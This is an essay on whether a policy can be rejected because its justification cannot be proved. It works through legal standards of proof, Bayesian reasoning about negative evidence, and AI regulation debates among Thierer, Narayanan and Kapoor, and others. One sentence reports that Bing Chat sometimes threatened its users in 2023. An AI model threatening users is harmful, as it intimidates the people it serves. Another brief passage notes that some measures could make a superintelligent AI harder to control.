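# Can a policy be rejected because its justification cannot be proved? Burden of proof in debates over technology risk

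## What a burden of proof is, and why a future harm cannot be proved in advance

A burden of proof is the duty to support a claim or proposal, where the side with that duty loses if it fails to meet it. The best-known example is the criminal trial, where a prosecutor who fails to prove guilt loses and the accused goes free without having to prove anything. People also argue about the burden of proof in debates over new technology. When someone proposes restricting a pesticide, a medical procedure or an artificial intelligence (AI) system because it might do serious harm, opponents may reply that the harm is unproven and the restriction should therefore be rejected. Supporters of the restriction can also place the burden on the other side, by arguing that the maker should first prove the product safe.

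Written out with its premises, the case against the restriction runs as follows.

1. This policy restricts what people may do.
2. Nobody can prove the harm that would justify it.
3. Governments should reject any restriction whose justification nobody can prove.
4. So governments should reject this policy.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Premise 1 is usually true. The difficulty is that "prove" must mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3. If it means "establish with certainty", premise 2 is true, but premise 3 would also rule out speed limits and kitchen hygiene rules. If it means "support with good evidence", premise 3 is much more plausible, but premise 2 becomes a factual claim that somebody has to check for each policy.

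An example helps distinguish the meanings of "burden of proof". A company wants to sell a new bread preservative. Some toxicologists suspect that eating it for decades damages the liver, and the government is considering a ban.

### Three questions in one phrase

Someone who tells an opponent "the burden of proof is on you" may mean that the opponent must speak first, that the opponent loses if the evidence is balanced, or that the opponent must accept the status quo until more is known. These burdens can fall on different sides in the same dispute.

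The classic text on which side must make its case first is Richard Whately's *Elements of Rhetoric* (fifth edition, 1836). For Whately, a "presumption" in favour of a view means that the view stands until someone brings a sufficient reason against it, not that it is probably true. He grants this presumption to every existing institution, because change is not good in itself and whoever wants a change should give a reason for it. He compares a debater who forgets this advantage to troops who leave a fortress they could have held and lose in the open field.

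Whately's rule puts the burden of proof both on supporters of a ban on the preservative, because a ban would change the law, and on its maker, because the preservative would change what people eat. Whately recognized that presumptions can conflict. In his example, someone wants to abolish an existing restriction. The presumption against change puts the burden on that person, who may reply that every restriction is in itself an evil, so its defenders must show that it prevents a greater evil. This second presumption is close to premise 3, but Whately does not say how strong the defenders' case must be.

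Later writers tied the burden to the conduct of the debate. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, reports Nicholas Rescher's idea of an initiating burden, which falls on the side that opens the dispute and stays there to the end. In a policy dispute, this favors whichever side can portray the other as having started it. Bodlović (2020), in *Informal Logic*, describes the burden broadly as an obligation to support one's position once someone challenges it. By that definition, the company also has a burden as soon as a toxicologist disputes its claim that the bread is safe.

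In law, the burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is closely balanced. The majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) distinguishes it from the burden of production, which determines who must come forward with evidence at a given point. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, thought the school district's plan for him was inadequate and wanted the district to pay for a private school. An administrative judge found the evidence close, placed the burden of persuasion on the parents, and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden on the party seeking relief, in this case the parents, so they lost.

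The Court thought the parents' best argument was that nobody should have to prove facts that only the opponent knows. It rejected the argument because the statute already gave parents access to school records and to an independent evaluation of the child. A member of the public facing a chemical company may not have such protections. The Court also remarked that the evidence is evenly balanced in very few cases. Such cases are probably more common in disputes over new technologies, where both sides may have little evidence.

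The burden of proof does not determine what happens while a question is unresolved. In *Schaffer*, a separate rule keeps the child in the current school placement during the dispute. Congress could have chosen the placement the parents wanted for that period, whoever carried the burden at the hearing. Whately's discussion of a prisoner awaiting trial shows the same separation. The accusers carry the whole burden, yet the prisoner remains in custody. Whately observes that if the presumption of innocence meant taking innocence for granted, the prisoner could walk out at once.

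Any rule about proof must specify three things: who has to supply the support (the *burden*), how strong that support must be (the *standard*), and what happens if nobody meets the burden (the *default*). For the preservative, the default is either to allow the bread on the shelves or to keep it off them. Walton points out that when a decision is forced, doing nothing is also a course of action, because it too affects what happens next.

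### How strong the proof must be

Courts in the English and American tradition mainly use three standards of proof. The ordinary civil standard requires a claim to be more likely true than not. English lawyers call this the balance of probabilities, and American lawyers call it the preponderance of the evidence. "Clear and convincing evidence" is a more demanding standard, and "beyond reasonable doubt", the criminal standard, is the most demanding of the three.

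The standard of proof is separate from the burden of proof, as a dispute about overtime pay shows. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), everyone agreed that an employer had to prove its sales staff were exempt from the overtime rules, but they disagreed about how strong the proof had to be. The lower courts had required clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously replaced this with the preponderance standard, which divides the risk of error roughly equally between the two sides. Higher standards apply where a statute or the Constitution requires them, and in a few cases where the government seeks to take unusually coercive action against an individual. The opinion's examples include taking away citizenship, confining someone to a psychiatric institution and ending parental rights.

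That list gives premise 3 some support, since the law does require more of a state that wants to coerce. But the examples are measures against particular people, whereas a ban on a preservative is a general rule about a product. Even in the most serious of these examples, the courts do not demand certainty. The criminal standard allows a conviction despite unreasonable doubts. According to Walton, the standard is high because convicting an innocent person is a greater injustice than letting a guilty one go free, so the system accepts that some guilty people will go free. The strength of proof required thus depends on how serious a mistake would be, which premise 3 leaves out.

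### What "unprovable" can mean

A critic who calls the danger from the preservative unprovable might mean that it is not certain. English judges have had to deal with this problem because damages often depend on what would have happened to somebody. In *Davies v Taylor* the question was whether a wife would have returned to her husband. Lord Reid's speech, quoted in *McGregor on Damages* (McGregor, 2009), contrasts this with questions about the past. A past event either happened or it did not, and if the evidence shows that it probably happened, the court treats it as proved. Lord Reid said that nobody can prove a future event, and he did not think the law foolish enough to suppose otherwise: "All that you can do is to evaluate the chance."

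Lord Diplock set out the rule for damages in *Mallett v McMonagle* (1970). A court deciding what happened in the past treats anything more probable than not as certain. When damages depend on what will happen in the future, the court estimates the chance and reflects it in the sum awarded, whether the chance is above or below one half. If an injured person has a 30 per cent chance of needing an operation that costs £10,000, the court can add about £3,000, even though the need for the operation has not been proved.

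This reasoning applies only partly to policy. The House of Lords' decision in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005) contains the same distinction between past facts and future prospects, along with a reminder that the claimant must ordinarily first prove a breach of duty and actual damage. The courts in these cases were estimating the consequences of a wrong, not deciding whether to restrain someone who had done nothing wrong. But in policy too, the impossibility of proving a future event is no reason to treat its chance as zero.

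Every forecast in the bread dispute is uncertain in this way. Nobody can be certain whether the preservative will damage livers, or whether a ban will raise prices as the bakers forecast. American food law accepts this. The federal rule on additives, as given in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), defines "safe" as a reasonable certainty among competent scientists that a substance is not harmful under its intended conditions of use. It adds that complete certainty of harmlessness is impossible in the present state of knowledge. Since no claim about the future is certain, this lack of certainty cannot be the reason for rejecting one policy and keeping another.

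A ban certainly takes away someone's freedom today, and a person who values freedom highly has a reason to want strong grounds for any ban. But that is a view about how much weight a restriction should carry, and it needs defending as such. Although the liver damage is conjecture, how much the ban will cost the bakers and their customers is also a forecast.

"Unprovable" may instead mean that the claim has no evidence behind it yet. This charge applies to some policies and not others. One suspected hazard may be supported by animal studies and a known biological mechanism, while another is supported only by a worried letter to a newspaper. The charge can also stop being true, since a study next year may supply the missing evidence. Its force depends a good deal on whether anyone has looked for that evidence.

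In the strongest sense, a claim cannot be proved if no observation could ever bear on it. Suppose a campaigner says that a preservative causes a harm that leaves no trace in anyone's body, behaviour or length of life. No study could count for or against that claim, so a government has good reason to set it aside. Few serious warnings about technology are like this, although some are vague enough to become untestable. An epidemic could confirm the undated claim "This preservative will one day cause an epidemic", but no number of healthy years could refute it. "It never will" has the opposite problem. Specifying a dose, a period and a disease usually makes either claim testable. Some tests would take thirty years or expose people to the very harm in question, which is a serious practical obstacle, but the claim is still testable in principle.

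### When finding nothing is evidence

Textbooks have long listed it as a fallacy to conclude that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. This fallacy is called the argument from ignorance, and both forms occur in disputes about technology. For example, some people argue that a preservative is safe because no one has shown that it is harmful, and others that it is harmful because no one has shown that it is safe.

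People regularly reason from missing evidence, often sensibly. Walton imagines a thorough FBI investigation that finds no sign that a man called Bob is a Soviet spy. It is reasonable to conclude that Bob is probably not a spy, so long as the conclusion stays open to revision. One could even say that the investigation has replaced ignorance about Bob with knowledge.

The thoroughness of the search is what matters, and probability theory makes this exact. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" with "this drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects". They analyse such arguments with three quantities. Let *h* be the probability, before testing, that a substance is harmful. Let *n* be the test's sensitivity, the chance that it detects harm in a harmful substance, and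 *l* its selectivity, the chance that it gives a clean result for a harmless one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability of harm after a clean result:

P(harmful | clean result) = (1 − *n*)*h* / [(1 − *n*)*h* + *l*(1 − *h*)]

Suppose the preservative starts with a 10 per cent probability of being harmful, and the test clears 90 per cent of harmless substances. If the test also catches 90 per cent of harmful ones, a clean result lowers the probability of harm to about 1.2 per cent. If it catches only 20 per cent of them, perhaps because it lasted six weeks and the suspected damage takes decades, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 9 per cent. "Studies have found no evidence of harm" is an accurate report in both cases, but in the second the result is barely any evidence that the preservative is safe.

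People seem to follow this reasoning at least roughly. Hahn and colleagues gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues on topical questions, including the dangers of cloning, and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how convinced a character should be. Arguments for a negative conclusion scored slightly lower than arguments for a positive one, 4.27 against 4.53. The reliability of the source mattered far more, with arguments from a good source scoring 5.58 and those from a poor one 3.21. The ratings measure what people find convincing, which may differ from what is correct, but here the pattern agrees with the theory.

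A second condition is that any evidence would have appeared in the record. If a railway timetable does not list Hatfield for a train, a traveller can infer that the train does not stop there, because timetables list all the stops. A colleague who has not said he will miss the staff picnic is more likely to attend if everyone else has answered the invitation than if nobody has. For the preservative, the absence of reported illness is some evidence that it is safe if doctors have to report suspected cases and know what to look for. Without such reporting, one would expect to hear of no cases whether or not people were falling ill.

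The points above concern what to believe, but a government also has to act. Oaksford and Hahn doubted whether the legal idea of a burden of proof belongs in everyday argument, because a court must reach a decision, while people in a discussion may only want to become more or less confident of something. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) responds by defending a model of burden for ordinary conversation that resembles the legal one in some ways but not others. Whichever side is right about conversation, a ministry must decide whether to license the preservative, just as a court must reach a verdict.

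It can be reasonable to act as if something is true without believing it. In Walton's example, Larry picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He should handle it as if it were loaded, and then check. He needs no evidence that it is loaded, because the precaution takes only a few seconds and wrongly assuming the gun is empty could kill someone. The precautionary principle applies the same reasoning to public policy, where precautions are seldom so easy to take.

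### Two kinds of error, and cases without probabilities

A government deciding whether to allow the preservative can make two kinds of mistake. It can ban a substance that would have been safe enough (a *false alarm*), and shoppers then pay more for bread that goes mouldy sooner. Or it can allow a substance that turns out to do serious harm (a *missed danger*).

With a given body of evidence, reducing false alarms generally means missing more dangers, and vice versa. Imagine a thousand new additives, a hundred of them harmful, and a test that correctly identifies 90 per cent of each kind. A government that bans whatever fails the test will stop 90 harmful additives, miss 10, and ban 90 harmless ones. If it requires a stronger result before banning an additive, so that only 1 per cent of harmless additives fail but 40 per cent of harmful ones pass, false alarms drop from 90 to 9 and missed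 dangers rise from 10 to 40. Better tests can reduce both errors at once, but a stricter standard of proof reduces false alarms only by letting more dangers through. Someone who demands proof before any restriction is choosing the second set of results, or a more extreme version of it. That may be the right choice if false alarms do great damage and missed dangers are mild and reversible. If the probabilities and the damage from each error can be estimated, one can calculate how probable a danger must be for restriction to have the lower expected loss.

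The calculation needs a starting figure, like the 10 per cent above. If the preservative belongs to a well-studied family of chemicals, the record of related chemicals can supply one. The decision is then made under *risk*, meaning that nobody knows the outcome but the probabilities are reasonably well founded. If the preservative is the first substance of its kind and the feared effect would appear only in the grandchildren of people who ate it, there may be no such record, and the figures experts offer may reflect little more than how cautious or optimistic they are. A situation with no well-founded probabilities is one of *deep uncertainty*. The boundary between the two is not sharp, since most real cases have some relevant history and people disagree about how relevant it is.

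Walton discusses decisions of this sort, in which people must act on plausible presumptions because certain or even probable knowledge will not arrive in time. He relates them to a disagreement between the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford and the American philosopher William James. Clifford held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James replied that such a strict rule would stifle action, because people must act on reasonable beliefs they cannot confirm. Walton mostly sides with James, provided that objective evidence takes priority wherever people can reasonably get it.

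Clifford's rule would not support premise 3 in any case. Under deep uncertainty, we have no well-founded probability that the preservative is harmful or harmless, so a person who follows Clifford should believe neither. The government still has to decide whether shops may sell the bread, and suspending belief gives it no more reason to ban the bread than to license it.

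## The case for requiring evidence before restricting a technology

A government that cannot tell whether a technology is dangerous still needs a default. Under the permissive standard, the technology may go ahead until someone shows that it is dangerous. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer has defended this standard for years under the name "permissionless innovation". In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that the default should be "innovation allowed" and that whoever wants to stop an experiment in advance carries the burden of proof.

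Thierer accepts regulation where someone has a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm, and in an interview with the Manhattan Institute he gave a new drug as an example. But he is inconsistent about how strong the case must be. Elsewhere in the book he asks for "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothetical, harm". By that wording, animal studies could not justify restricting the bread preservative until somebody fell ill. The position is more defensible if good evidence of harm that has not yet happened also counts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside observed harm.

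In a 2017 talk, *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything*, Thierer listed five claims that shift the burden of proof to opponents of a technology. Three are that innovation is the most important determinant of long-term human well-being, that people learn and adapt by trial and error, and that flexible remedies after the event are almost always better than controls imposed beforehand. The other two are that restrictions should be a last resort and that policy should rest on evidence of concrete potential harm, not on worst-case scenarios. The last two largely restate the permissive standard. The first three are about how the world works, so a critic can ask for evidence of them too.

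### Reasons that other people can accept

Suppose a minister wants to stop companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, because some researchers fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction. A programmer who finds this fear far-fetched would lose tools she uses every day. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask how a government could justify such a restriction to people who, like her, doubt the risk.

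Narayanan and Kapoor start from what they call a core principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Governments therefore owe an explanation to the people they restrict, and if the restriction depends on a forecast, the forecaster has to supply that explanation. Someone who publishes odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them, because readers are free to ignore them, but people can't ignore a forecast once a government acts on it. Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that nobody can justify a particular probability of extinction from AI, since there are no comparable past events and no tested theory to derive it from. They conclude that reasonable people can reject these forecasts, and that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of them.

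This argument is better than the claim that a policy fails if its justification cannot be proved, because it does not require certainty. It also leaves governments many options. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. For lower-stakes measures, such as preparing for economic disruption, they think it matters less whether every reasonable person accepts a forecast.

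Narayanan and Kapoor's longer essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) contrasts licensing AI developers, which restricts freedom, with funding defences against AI risks, which does not. It also draws on the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their interests, and others were scholars and advocates of progress. In the two authors' experience, many in the second group objected mainly because they thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority. That is some evidence that people care about the principle, but it does not show that the principle is correct, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept is open to debate.

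### Benefits that nobody misses

If the government approves the preservative and it makes people ill, some of them may be diagnosed, hire lawyers and have their stories reported in the newspaper. If the government bans a harmless preservative, families pay a little more for bread year after year, and hardly anyone connects the expense with the ban. Thierer takes this contrast from the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat, who distinguished the effects of a policy that people see from those they don't. Officials who respond to complaints will hear more about missed dangers than about false alarms, so they will tend to restrict too much. Requiring evidence before a restriction is a way to correct for this tendency.

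Thierer's main example is the Internet, which was closed to commerce until 1989. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending commercial e-mail over ARPAnet, the Internet's forerunner, was antisocial and illegal. Thierer thinks the people behind the rule meant well but could not imagine what they were preventing. No one could see what the prohibition had held back until the network opened to business and online shops, search engines and social networks appeared.

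The example shows that a restriction can cause an enormous loss that nobody notices at the time. It is weaker evidence about how often safety rules cause such losses, because this restriction governed the use of a government research network and was not a response to a suspected danger.

A more recent version of the argument comes from a pseudonymous Chartered Engineer who works on complex software systems. prof serious (2026), in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, points out that established industries are visible and organized, while the future beneficiaries of an immature technology are hard to identify. Restrictions may also benefit leading companies by making it harder for newcomers to raise money and compete.

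Some harms are just as hard to see, however. If the preservative slightly raises the rate of liver disease thirty years from now, none of the patients will know that bread was the cause. Officials will then hear only from the bakers who want to use the preservative. So the argument from the hidden losses of restriction supports a demanding standard of proof only where missed dangers are more visible than those losses. The argument also doesn't establish how large the losses are. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits people lose when policies restrict the availability of AI.

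### Learning by trying

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, on whom Thierer draws, described the demand for advance assurance as "trial without error". He argued that people who must know how something will turn out before they try it cannot try anything. He also argued that if trying new things becomes harder, people keep their old practices, including hazardous ones. For example, bread without a preservative goes mouldy, and mould can be bad for people too.

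Supporters of requiring evidence worry mainly about circularity. A government restricts a technology because its effects are uncertain. The restriction then prevents the testing and use that would reveal those effects, and the remaining uncertainty becomes the reason for keeping the restriction. Rules can also shape an immature technology because engineers design around them. Years later, it may be easier to repeal a rule than to undo its technical consequences.

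Instead of early restrictions, prof serious proposes an observatory, a body with access to data on a technology's use and reports of incidents and near misses, and with enough expertise to interpret them. It would communicate directly with authorities that could quickly order changes to a system or restrict a particular use. Those authorities could act on test results and near misses without waiting for casualties.

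The strength of the learning argument depends on the restriction. A ban on selling the preservative would leave toxicologists free to study it, and we would learn very little from thirty years of unrestricted sales if nobody recorded who ate the bread. The argument is stronger for technologies whose problems appear only in widespread use. It also relies on the assumption that people survive their mistakes and can correct them, which those who worry about existential risk doubt.

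Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that learning is the priority and conclude that some regulation should come early. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because such rules produce the missing evidence. Their proposals include registering the most capable models with the government, reporting risk assessments and serious incidents, and protecting whistleblowers.

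Companies have reasons to keep this kind of information to themselves. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and according to Casper and colleagues, the company never published a report on what went wrong. They also cite legal advice warning companies against writing down the dangers of their products, in case the documents surface in a lawsuit. The observatory would presumably meet the same reluctance. Unless companies volunteered their data, a law would have to compel them to share it before anyone had proved that their products were dangerous.

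An advocate of the permissive standard may worry that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that if the reports lead legislators to go further, evidence-based policy is working as intended. They are rather quick to call the cost of registration practically negligible, since paperwork can have hidden costs too. But Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. The serious disagreement is over how much evidence a government needs before it limits what companies may build or release.

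### More evidence for larger commitments

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), including Narayanan, argue that how much evidence is needed depends on the policy. They ask for a high evidentiary standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". Less burdensome and more reversible measures can presumably rest on weaker evidence. They call for more research on risks, early-warning systems and reporting of harmful incidents, and suggest that a registry of capable models might help. They describe current scientific understanding of AI risk as "quite limited", so they are clearly willing to start some of this work without waiting for proof of harm.

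They also want researchers and policymakers to plan in advance how to respond to possible developments. For the preservative, a government might announce that it will stop sales if two independent studies find liver damage in animals at realistic doses. The toxicologists expect such findings and the bakers do not, but both might accept the rule as fair. Announcing the rule beforehand also makes it harder to change the criteria once the results come in.

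Casper and colleagues find the proposal too vague. One of its milestones is a taxonomy of AI risks, and they point out that a detailed one already existed. Without clear criteria for reaching a milestone, opponents of regulation could claim indefinitely that the groundwork is unfinished. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the proposal's seventeen authors had industry ties that the original document did not disclose. A note added later says that several authors had unlisted affiliations. The undisclosed ties are a reason to examine the argument carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong.

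Bommasani and colleagues do not define "highly committal". Kapoor and Narayanan come closer to a definition in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable capabilities justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release. For Kapoor and Narayanan, three factors make an intervention extraordinary:

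- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of anticipated harm and not harm that has occurred or that someone has demonstrated. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive measure could deal with the risk.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

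An intervention can count as extraordinary without having all three features, but the more of them it has, the stronger the justification it needs. The table applies the test to four invented cases.

| Measure | Anticipated harm | Restricts someone not directly responsible | Bypasses normal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law banning the preservative because of a suspected mechanism | Yes | No | No |
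| A law limiting the release of AI models because criminals might misuse them | Yes | Yes | No |
| An emergency order with the same content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A law restricting an AI system after it has caused accidents | No | No | No |

Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild and export controls on computer chips modest. Among actual proposals, they object most to nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands. The techniques for building AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that rivals catch up with the leading models within months. To enforce nonproliferation, a government would have to license releases, restrict models that anyone can download, and perhaps control the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of extraordinary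 measures to say in advance where they would stop.

Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is mainly about misuse, where the company is a bystander to someone else's crime. If the feared harm would instead come from the company's own system acting in ways nobody intended, restricting the company should need less justification by their test.

### Resilience as the less restrictive alternative

Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience as an alternative to restriction. The legal scholars Marchant and Stevens define resilience as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Society dealt with computer worms without restricting access to computers. Software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their code automatically and distributed fixes faster. Tools that find vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them. For biological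 attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI, so a government can justify them to people who disagree about the risks of AI.

They acknowledge that this approach can cause harm. Fifteen-year-olds could once bring down major shopping sites and search engines. AI might again give attackers an advantage, and schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

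Another difficulty is that governments have to build the resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan blame weak state capacity for how little the United States has done, and say that restricting a few companies is politically easier than coordinating many agencies. But if Congress may never fund a defence programme, a regulator does not really have that programme as an alternative to a restriction today. Kapoor and Narayanan also present it as an advantage that AI companies do not have to pay for resilience, but this means that taxpayers have to pay, along with the hospitals and schools that need protecting.

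Some resilience measures do not suit every possible future. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups and describe three as "no regret" policies that will help however AI develops. They acknowledge that measures in the fourth group, which include promoting open models and spreading regulation across competing agencies, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend pursuing these measures, cautiously and with a readiness to change course.

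### Evidence of marginal risk

Evidence that criminals use AI does not show that AI has made crime worse, because they might have committed the same crimes without it. Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds to what people could already do. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to make a poison with the help of a search engine, and 10 succeed. If 13 of the 1,000 would succeed with a chatbot instead, the chatbot's marginal risk is three extra successes a year.

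Bommasani and colleagues recommend this comparison for research on AI risks. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes it a condition for new regulation in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He would depart from the existing rules for computer systems only once we understand the marginal risks of AI. He defines these more narrowly than Bommasani and colleagues do, as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy. His past example of such a risk is the Internet worm. He sees mostly false alarms about AI. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, he writes, but by 2024 far more powerful models had been in use for years with little effect on security threats.

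Casado has been open about his conflict of interest. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that a venture capitalist clearly has a bias and should not be driving the conversation. His reading of the evidence dates from December 2024, before Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about hospitals and power grids, so someone who says policy should follow the evidence has to check that reading against what has come out since.

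Comparing each chatbot only with its predecessor can hide how much risk has accumulated. If there are 10 successful poisoners at the start and each year's chatbot adds three, each increase looks small, but after five years the total is 25. Comparing success rates can also miss a risk if an easier method attracts more people to try. Casper and colleagues note that any forecast of future marginal risk will be speculative to some degree, and under Casado's rule that speculation always counts in favour of the existing law.

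Requiring evidence is more useful for designing a restriction than for deciding whether to delay it. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, assumes that AI is risky, as electricity and teenage drivers are, and asks where exactly the risk arises and whether a proposed rule targets that point. If chatbots help poisoners mainly by telling them where to buy ingredients, controlling the ingredients may do more good than controlling chatbots.

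### What the permissive side has not proved

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their essay on risk forecasts that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader objected in a comment, "Doesn't uncertainty cuts both ways?" The reader asked how anyone can know that a policy would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader also thought that a policy should be helpful whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible.

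Narayanan and Kapoor answer this in a note to the essay, where they call the burden of evidence "asymmetric". They argue that advocates of restrictions rely on high risk estimates to limit other people's freedom, so they must justify those estimates, including against the charge that they are inflated. Opponents of restrictions have no matching duty to show that the estimates are not too low.

This reply succeeds on one point. A government can permit the preservative without asserting that it is safe, on the grounds that nobody has shown it to be dangerous and people may sell what nobody has shown to be dangerous. But that position depends on a moral rule about freedom, since the evidence is equally thin on both sides. The reply also doesn't support the permissive side's own predictions that restrictions on AI would backfire and that society will adapt in time. Narayanan and Kapoor accept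 in their 2025 essay that the consequences of every option, including inaction, are uncertain in both direction and size.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), law professor Matthew Tokson argues that the rule about freedom, which bars the state from acting on beliefs reasonable people can reject, would strike down a huge number of existing laws if anyone took it seriously. He points out that policymakers have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the risks. Reasonable people have disputed all of those policies.

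Tokson's charge depends on who counts as reasonable. If anyone who has thought about the matter and disagrees counts, Tokson is right, and few laws would survive. The principle is more plausible if reasonable people are those who give proper weight to the available evidence and expertise. But then it no longer settles the AI case by itself, because someone has to show that a person who weighs the evidence properly could still dismiss the danger.

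Narayanan and Kapoor's best defense of the principle seems to be their own remark that lower-stakes policies need less justification. Most food and traffic rules would then be acceptable, and the principle would apply in full only to very burdensome restrictions. But this would make legitimacy a matter of degree, much like the sliding standard of Bommasani and colleagues, and a sufficiently serious and well-supported danger could justify even those restrictions.

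### Exposing other people to risk

So far only the government has had to justify itself, because it interferes with people, but a company that sells a dangerous preservative also interferes with them. Most of us think we have a right not to be harmed by others, and many philosophers add a right not to be exposed by others to a risk of harm. If these philosophers are correct, the company also owes its customers a justification, even if nobody falls ill.

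Almost everything we do puts somebody at risk. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of making toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of killing someone else. A right against every such risk would forbid making toast. One obvious fix is to limit the right to high risks, such as those of Russian roulette. Smith's own proposal distinguishes two ways of thinking about risk, by how probable the harm is and by how abnormal it would be.

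Robert Nozick, who defended individual rights and a minimal state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thought risk posed a serious problem for any theory of natural rights, because it is hard to say how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. He was willing to let a community prohibit some risky activities if it compensated the people the prohibition disadvantaged. For example, a state that forbids someone with epilepsy to drive may owe that person help with other transport. By this reasoning, even a strong believer in liberty could accept some bans on risks that may never materialize, so long as the banned party does not bear the whole burden.

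In *Risk*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2013) starts with the people exposed to a risk, asking when it is justified to expose them, whether their consent is enough, and what a fair distribution of risks would require. In other work he has proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, which is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving might qualify, since drivers endanger one another and all of them get to use the roads. It would be harder to justify a preservative whose makers take the profit while their customers' grandchildren bear the risk, or an AI system that endangers people who never use it.

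### The presumption of liberty

A defender of the permissive standard can agree that nobody is free to endanger others without good reason, but hold that whoever alleges a danger must show that it exists. If suspicion alone were enough, anyone could block anything. *Liberty, Presumption of*, an entry in an online libertarian encyclopedia, defines the presumption as the view that people may perform any feasible act without first showing that there is no sufficient reason against it, so a challenger has to produce a reason. A practical argument for this rule is that the challenger needs only one good reason, while the person who wants to act would have to rule out every possible one.

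The idea that restrictions must be justified has a long history in liberal thought. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* traces it to John Locke, who held that people are naturally free to act without asking anyone's permission, and to John Stuart Mill, who put the burden of proof on those who favour "any restriction or prohibition". It lists Joel Feinberg, Stanley Benn and John Rawls as more recent supporters. These philosophers disagree about how much the state should do, so the presumption is not limited to opponents of regulation.

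Not everyone accepts that liberty is the default. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2018) recalls that for Thomas Hobbes the default was obedience to the law, and people were free only where the law was silent. The writer doubts that liberty in general is the default in any society, although particular liberties enjoy strong presumptions. If so, a defender of permissionless innovation has to argue for the particular freedom to sell a new technology, and cannot simply rely on the strong presumptions in favour of free speech or innocence.

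Even if we accept the presumption of liberty, it settles less than its supporters sometimes suggest. It places the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction but leaves the standard of proof open, so a couple of good animal studies might be enough. It also doesn't excuse the company from disclosing what it knows. If only the developer can examine an AI model, outsiders who must prove it dangerous have far less access to evidence than the parents had in *Schaffer v. Weast*. The presumption is therefore fairest when combined with the reporting rules that Casper and colleagues want.

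### The reversal test

People also prefer existing arrangements simply because they exist. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord designed the reversal test, published in the journal *Ethics* in 2006, to detect this bias. Their main example was human intelligence, which many people think it would be bad to raise by medical means and few think it would be good to lower. Someone who rejects both changes should be able to explain why the present level is about right. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. There can be good explanations, such as the cost or danger of making the change.

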